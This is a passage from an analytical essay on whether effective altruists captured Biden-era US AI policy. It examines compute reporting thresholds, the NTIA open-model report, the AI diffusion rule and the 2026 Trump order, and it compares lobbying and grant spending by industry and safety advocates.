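The thresholds were also provisional. The commerce secretary could redefine them "as needed on a regular basis", and the order set no minimum. Even an unchanged threshold would have covered more companies every year as computing became cheaper. In October 2023, all open models had been trained with well under 10²⁶ operations, but by July 2024 Meta had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ to train its largest, Llama 3.1 405B, and its next one could easily have exceeded the threshold. *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), a podcast from Andreessen's firm, blames "executive orders that chilled innovation". The reporting itself can't have discouraged much innovation, but investors also try to guess what the next rule will be.

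Their biggest worry was that reporting might lead to control. Anyone who wanted to license AI developers would start by finding out who was training large models, where the big clusters were and who held the weights, and the reports would have included all of this. Narayanan and colleagues, who thought the order was good news for open models on balance, warned that the registry "might be a stepping stone for licensing or liability requirements". The order's text doesn't show whether Biden's officials meant to use it that way, but what they did in their remaining fifteen months in office is better evidence than a guess about their intentions.

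### Open models and the diffusion rule

The obvious opportunity to go further was the study of open models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a branch of the Commerce Department. *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models Widely Available*, NTIA's request for public comment, warned that malicious actors could adapt such models and that nobody would be monitoring them. NTIA's report, published on 30 July 2024, two weeks after the podcast, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time. It advised the government to keep watching the risks and be ready to act.

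Biden's officials declined to recommend limits on open models, which counts heavily against the claim of capture. Many safety advocates wanted limits on the most capable open models because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. The officials had a formal process, a statement of the problem that was sympathetic to those concerns, and a chance to recommend limits. They did advise continued monitoring, so limits remained possible and investors in open models still had some reason to worry.

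The critics' case is much stronger against the AI diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department issued on 13 January 2025. It required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. Eighteen close allies were largely exempt, while most other countries faced caps on the computing power they could import. The rule also required export licences for model weights for the first time, but only for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Biden's order had introduced that threshold for reporting, and its critics had feared it would later be used for licensing.

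The rule also favoured large companies. Big cloud providers could apply for a status that let them build data centres in many countries without a separate licence for each, if they kept most of their computing power in the United States and allied countries. A small competitor would have struggled to qualify. This is stronger evidence for Andreessen's story about a few firms working closely with the government than anything in the October 2023 order. But it is far from proof of a cartel, since Nvidia and Oracle, both very large companies, strongly criticised the rule.

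The diffusion rule did not restrict open weights. It also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open one, on the reasoning that restricting them was pointless when anyone could download a better model. It did not require an American company to get a licence to train a model or release it to Americans. Its main purpose was to keep advanced computing away from China. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it.

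### Compared with the proposals of 2023

Several people wanted much stricter limits on AI than Biden imposed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The pause would therefore have applied to models trained with more than about a fifth of the computation at which Biden's order required only a report.

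Licensing also had respectable backing. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed requiring developers of advanced general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent body. A paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group with many ties to effective altruism, called for licences, audits, liability and, in some cases, withholding models from release (Narayanan and colleagues list both proposals). The order included none of these measures. It called for tests and reports, which the leading companies had already partly promised in July 2023.

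### Compared with 2026

Trump's order on advanced AI, signed on 2 June 2026, looks milder on paper than Biden's. It instructs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to design a voluntary framework for developers, and a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" (McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). Models are selected by their capabilities in cyberattack and defence (the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), whereas Biden's order used the amount of computing that went into them. Developers may give the government access up to 30 days before release. Techdirt reported that the White House was still keeping its criteria secret as of August. A start-up therefore cannot check for itself whether the order covers its model, whereas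 in 2023 it could read Biden's threshold in the Federal Register and work out whether it had to report.

The word "voluntary" soon became doubtful. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and did not let them return until 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare article on the administration's "de facto" licensing system. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Dean Ball, who worked on Trump's AI policy in the White House, called the result an involuntary licensing regime in all but name, and complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed" (reprinted by Techdirt). Biden's administration never forced an American company to withdraw a model, so his order was moderate by this standard.

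The comparison only partly supports Biden's defenders, because the models had changed by 2026. Defense One (2026) attributes the Trump administration's shift to Anthropic's Mythos, a model good enough at finding security holes to alarm Washington. Trump's officials were reacting to an existing model, while Biden's had been preparing for models that might be built later. Someone who thinks governments should wait for evidence of danger could therefore consistently defend the 2026 measures and call the 2023 order premature.

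Nothing that happened in 2026 can show what Biden's officials wanted in 2023. A president probably can't license AI developers in the US without an act of Congress, and Congress was not going to pass one. So officials who hoped for permanent control of the industry could have settled for the same reporting rule as officials who only wanted to know what the companies were building.

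## Did industry outspend safety advocates, and does that answer the claim?

Industry spent far more on lobbying in Washington than safety advocates did, but that is a weak answer to the claim that effective altruists captured Biden's AI policy. Most of the money in the usual comparison probably had nothing to do with AI, and the comparison leaves out philanthropic grants, the critics' main complaint.

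The argument that industry outspent safety advocates predates the October 2023 executive order. A few days after Politico's investigation of Open Philanthropy's network, Fortune (2023) compared the network's fellowships with the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent on federal lobbying in 2022. The Center for AI Policy, a safety group, later made a similar point about OpenAI and Microsoft. The most careful version is Henshall (2024), *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, in Time magazine, which reported that the big technology companies had "significantly outspent other organizations" but that the exact amount they spent on AI was unknown. Safety advocates have since used the argument against David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts. No interviewer appears to have asked Andreessen about the figures.

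### What the lobbying reports show

Organizations that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. They give one total and a list of issues, so a company that lobbies on tax, privacy and AI doesn't reveal how much it spent on each. ProPublica, a news organization that publishes the reports, warns that lobbyists round their figures to the nearest $10,000, can leave out very small sums, and sometimes wrongly include other spending, such as money spent lobbying state governments. These inaccuracies hardly matter for Meta, but they could distort the figures for a small non-profit.

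In the table below, the figures for the five large firms and Andreessen Horowitz come from Axios (2025). Those for OpenAI and Anthropic come from Tech Edition's *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025), which used data from OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks political money. Safety advocates' spending is harder to measure. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for rules against catastrophic risks from AI, began in July 2023. Cause IQ, a database of non-profits, lists its total spending that year as $139,139, so it spent at most that much on lobbying. The 2024 figure for safety advocates comes from a single quarterly report by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), another group that wants AI rules.

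| | 2023, all issues | 2024, all issues | How much concerned AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $19.3M | $24.2M | An unknown part |
| Amazon | $17.8M | $17.6M | An unknown part |
| Google | $12.0M | $12.1M | An unknown part |
| Apple | $9.6M | $7.7M | An unknown part |
| Microsoft | $9.0M | $9.5M | An unknown part |
| *Five large firms together* | *$67.7M* | *$71.1M* | |
| OpenAI | $0.26M | $1.76M | Nearly all |
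| Anthropic | $0.28M | $0.72M | Nearly all |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $0.95M | $1.7M | Part; also cryptocurrency |
| Safety advocates | Under $0.14M (Action Fund) | $0.23M in July–September (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | Nearly all |

The last row doesn't cover every safety group. Henshall's article, in the copy that Espiritdescali reposted, mentions two that lobbied for the first time in 2023. Sources also disagree about how much some of the companies spent. For example, the Center for AI Policy puts OpenAI's spending at $380,000 for 2023 and $1.13 million for 2024. Even so, the five large firms spent far more than everyone else in the table.

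The same five firms had been spending about this much for years, though. They spent nearly $69 million in 2022, when AI was still a minor topic in Washington, and about $71 million in 2024, when it was a major one. Their total hardly changed, so they would probably have spent most of this money even if nobody had proposed any AI rules. Axios reported that the technology industry's spending rose much more, from $68 million to $85.6 million, but the first figure matches the total for five firms and the second matches the total for nine. Those nine spent about $78.5 million in 2023, so the real increase was about 9%.

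Lobbyist counts measure AI lobbying a little more directly than spending totals do. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, from a consumer group critical of corporate power, searched lobbying reports for AI and related subjects such as self-driving cars. It found 3,410 lobbyists in 2023, counting a person once for each client, and 85% of them worked for companies or business groups. The rest included lobbyists for hospitals, unions and a pensioners' group, and safety groups accounted for only a tiny fraction of the total.

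But not all of these lobbyists worked on advanced AI. The second-largest employer on the list was Intuit, which makes tax software, and the technology industry supplied only a fifth of the total. A later Public Citizen report, *Generative Influence*, found that 26% of all federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, up from 11% in 2022, but cautioned that they worked on many other issues too. Keyword searches also pick up lobbying unrelated to AI. In *Feeling the Elephant*, the blogger cainhillier searched for lobbying on whether federal law should override state AI laws and found that nearly all the early matches concerned banks and other financial institutions. He still concluded that large technology companies dominate the information that reaches congressional staff.

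### Adding the grants

Open Philanthropy's main grants to CSET, RAND and Horizon came to about $126 million from 2019 to 2023, or roughly $25 million a year. Hardly any of this would appear in lobbying reports. The next table adds that yearly amount to the safety advocates' side for 2023, plus $1 million for lobbying by all safety groups that year, which is probably a generous estimate.

| Industry spending counted | Industry | Safety advocates | Ratio |
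|---|---|---|---|
| All lobbying by the eight companies above, without the grants on the other side | $69.2M | $1M | 69 to 1 |
| The same, with the grants | $69.2M | $26.2M | 2.6 to 1 |
| A fifth of the five large firms' lobbying and all of the other three's, with the grants | $15.0M | $26.2M | 0.6 to 1 |
| All lobbying by every organization that lobbied on AI, with the grants | $957M | $26.2M | 37 to 1 |

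The one-fifth share is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true share. The two sides would have spent equal amounts if a little over a third of the large firms' lobbying money had gone to AI. The share in 2023 was probably lower, since these companies were also lobbying on competition law, privacy and children's safety online. So Open Philanthropy quite possibly spent more on AI policy that year than the five largest technology firms spent lobbying on it.

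The $957 million in the last row is OpenSecrets' figure for those organizations' lobbying on all issues, including drug prices and bank rules, though people sometimes mistake it for spending on AI alone. Its one advantage is that it includes trade groups such as the Chamber of Commerce, which had more lobbyists on AI-related issues than any single company.

The grants should be examined as closely as the lobbying. RAND's share included $10 million for biosecurity, and much of CSET's work was about China. Industry also pays for university laboratories, think tanks and congressional fellows, but nobody seems to have added up these payments. They are the closest equivalent to Open Philanthropy's grants, and including them would move the ratio back towards industry, possibly by a lot.

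Fortune reported that Sacks put the "Doomer Industrial Complex" at $1 billion, citing research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology writer who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned about AI. That figure covers a whole network of think tanks, non-profits and futurists, so, like the $957 million, it doesn't measure spending on Biden's policy.

### When they spent it, and what they wanted

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, so only money spent before then could have influenced it. According to Public Citizen, the number of lobbyists who approached the White House about AI rose from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth, but two-thirds of the fourth quarter came after the signing. Public Citizen attributes part of the increase to the order itself, which gave agencies dozens of new tasks for lobbyists to lobby on. Andreessen Horowitz's spending rose by about 80% in 2024,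 which was also too late to affect the order.

The dates also make it hard to blame safety advocates' lobbying for the order. The Action Fund was about three months old when Biden signed it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation did not register until March 2024. Any influence effective altruists had on the order came through advisers and officials, so lobbying reports are the wrong place to look for it.

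Andreessen's firm first listed the National Security Council among the bodies it lobbied in the second quarter of 2024, according to *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*, a TechCrunch article from August 2025. That fits the May 2024 date he gives for the White House meetings.

More seriously, the spending reply treats industry as one side. Under the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory, big companies lobby *for* regulation because it protects them. Fortune (2023) quotes Andreessen saying that companies in regulated industries need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people", which start-ups can't afford. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was meant to rein in the big banks but, in his view, left them as powerful as ever. On this theory, spending by OpenAI and Microsoft supports his claim, since both publicly backed licences for advanced AI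 in 2023.

This objection is good but limited. OpenAI and Microsoft account for $9.3 million of the 2023 total. Meta, which had committed heavily to open models, spent more than twice as much, and Andreessen sits on its board. Henshall reported that companies that supported regulation in public were often much less keen on it in private. If the large developers really did want the rules, that weakens Sacks's later charge that effective altruists were behind them.

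### Does money buy policy?

Political scientists have had difficulty showing that the side with more money wins. The best-known study is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. They sampled 98 issues on which lobbyists were active in Washington, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue from 1999 to 2002. They compared the opposing sides' resources, including lobbying budgets and campaign donations, with the policy outcomes and found a weak relationship. Policy didn't change on most of the issues, and the best predictor of success was defending the existing policy.

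Part of their explanation is that rich groups often oppose each other or side with poor ones, which is roughly what happened with AI. They also explain that existing policy already reflects powerful groups' past victories, so the finding doesn't mean that money is useless. The finding fits what happened to licensing fairly well, since safety advocates and OpenAI both wanted a large change and the people who preferred no change won. It applies less well to the October 2023 order, which a president could issue without Congress passing a bill.

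Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff offered a different account of lobbying in their 2006 article "Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy", which presents a mathematical model rather than case studies. In the model, a legislator cares about several issues but has limited time and staff. Lobbyists supply research, political intelligence and draft text to legislators who already agree with them, so that those legislators can do more on the issue than they could alone. This would explain why lobbyists spend so much time with their allies, which makes little sense if they aim to change minds.

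The model is about Congress, but it fits RAND's reported role in the order better than it fits most corporate lobbying. A few experts who can draft a technical reporting rule at short notice may help a busy White House more than dozens of lobbyists asking for meetings, so a group's small budget is weak evidence that it had little influence. However, such a subsidy works only on officials who already share the group's goals. It could have helped Biden's staff act faster and more specifically on AI risk without giving outsiders control over them.

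*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews about how industry influences AI policy. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and think-tank researchers, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss, in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and industry's influence on academics in ten. They considered donations and gifts important in only four.

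Most interviewees did not think anyone had captured US AI policy. Their main worry was that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation to keep out competitors, and one of those thought the idea irrelevant when training a model costs a billion dollars. This is evidence against Andreessen's cartel theory, but it is not very strong, since the sample was small and the researchers found some interviewees through people they knew.

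The study's lead author, Kevin Wei, was a fellow at RAND, which is one of the parties to the dispute, and RAND's ethics committee approved the research. Wei and colleagues define capture as something that *industry* does, so their interviews were very unlikely to uncover capture by a philanthropic network. They also question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, including those in Andreessen's writings, because the accusations seem to serve the accuser's interests. A reader who distrusts RAND will not find that persuasive, although the point about Andreessen's interests is fair.

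Andreessen himself told the Lex Fridman Podcast that recent data seem to show that "money doesn't win the political battles" (01:45:05). He was defending Elon Musk's political spending, and he cited Hillary Clinton and Kamala Harris, who had both outspent Trump and lost. Voters hear about presidential candidates constantly whatever anybody spends, so money might have much more influence over a technical rule that few people follow. Still, if Andreessen is right, the sizes of Meta's lobbying budget and Open Philanthropy's grants both prove little. That would weaken Sacks's case, which relies heavily on who funded whom, at least as much as the reply about industry spending.

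### Spending since Biden left office

AI companies' spending on lobbying has grown quickly. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company, and the leading technology and AI companies together passed $100 million for the first time, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, both records. Anthropic's spending that quarter was about three times what the two companies together spent in all of 2023. Fortune (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together employed 307 lobbyists that quarter.

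Bloomberg Government calculated that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work alone in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) cites another Bloomberg Government analysis, which found more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. These figures are inconsistent, because a 36% rise to $53 million implies about $39 million in early 2025, which is more than the supposed record at the end of that year. The two analyses presumably counted different things, so they can't be combined to show a trend.

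The biggest change is in election spending. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules, raised $125 million in 2025. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to reports collected in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Andreessen has backed the PAC even though he thinks money doesn't win political battles. Brockman and his wife gave $12.5 million each (Sludge (2026)).

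On the other side, former congressman Brad Carson set out to raise about $50 million for candidates who favour regulation. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic employees and donors loosely tied to effective altruism took part in the early discussions. Anthropic then gave $20 million to Public First, the group Carson runs with another former congressman, Chris Stewart. An AI company is now a major funder of the campaign for AI rules, so comparing industry's spending with safety advocates' makes even less sense than it did in 2023.

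Leading the Future's advantage over Carson's original target is about two and a half to one, far smaller than the gap in lobbying. The blogger danieleth argued in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that it may matter even less than it seems, because each extra dollar of political spending achieves less than the one before. Sludge reported that by April 2026 the AI industry's groups had won nearly all the primaries they had spent on, and had put more than $2.4 million into the effort against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote one of the first major state bills on AI safety. A high success rate is weak evidence that the money worked, since donors like to back candidates who are already likely to win. But politicians can't easily tell whether the money worked either. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that many elected officials took Andreessen Horowitz's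 2023 promise of campaign donations as opposition to *any* regulation of general-purpose AI, well before Leading the Future existed.
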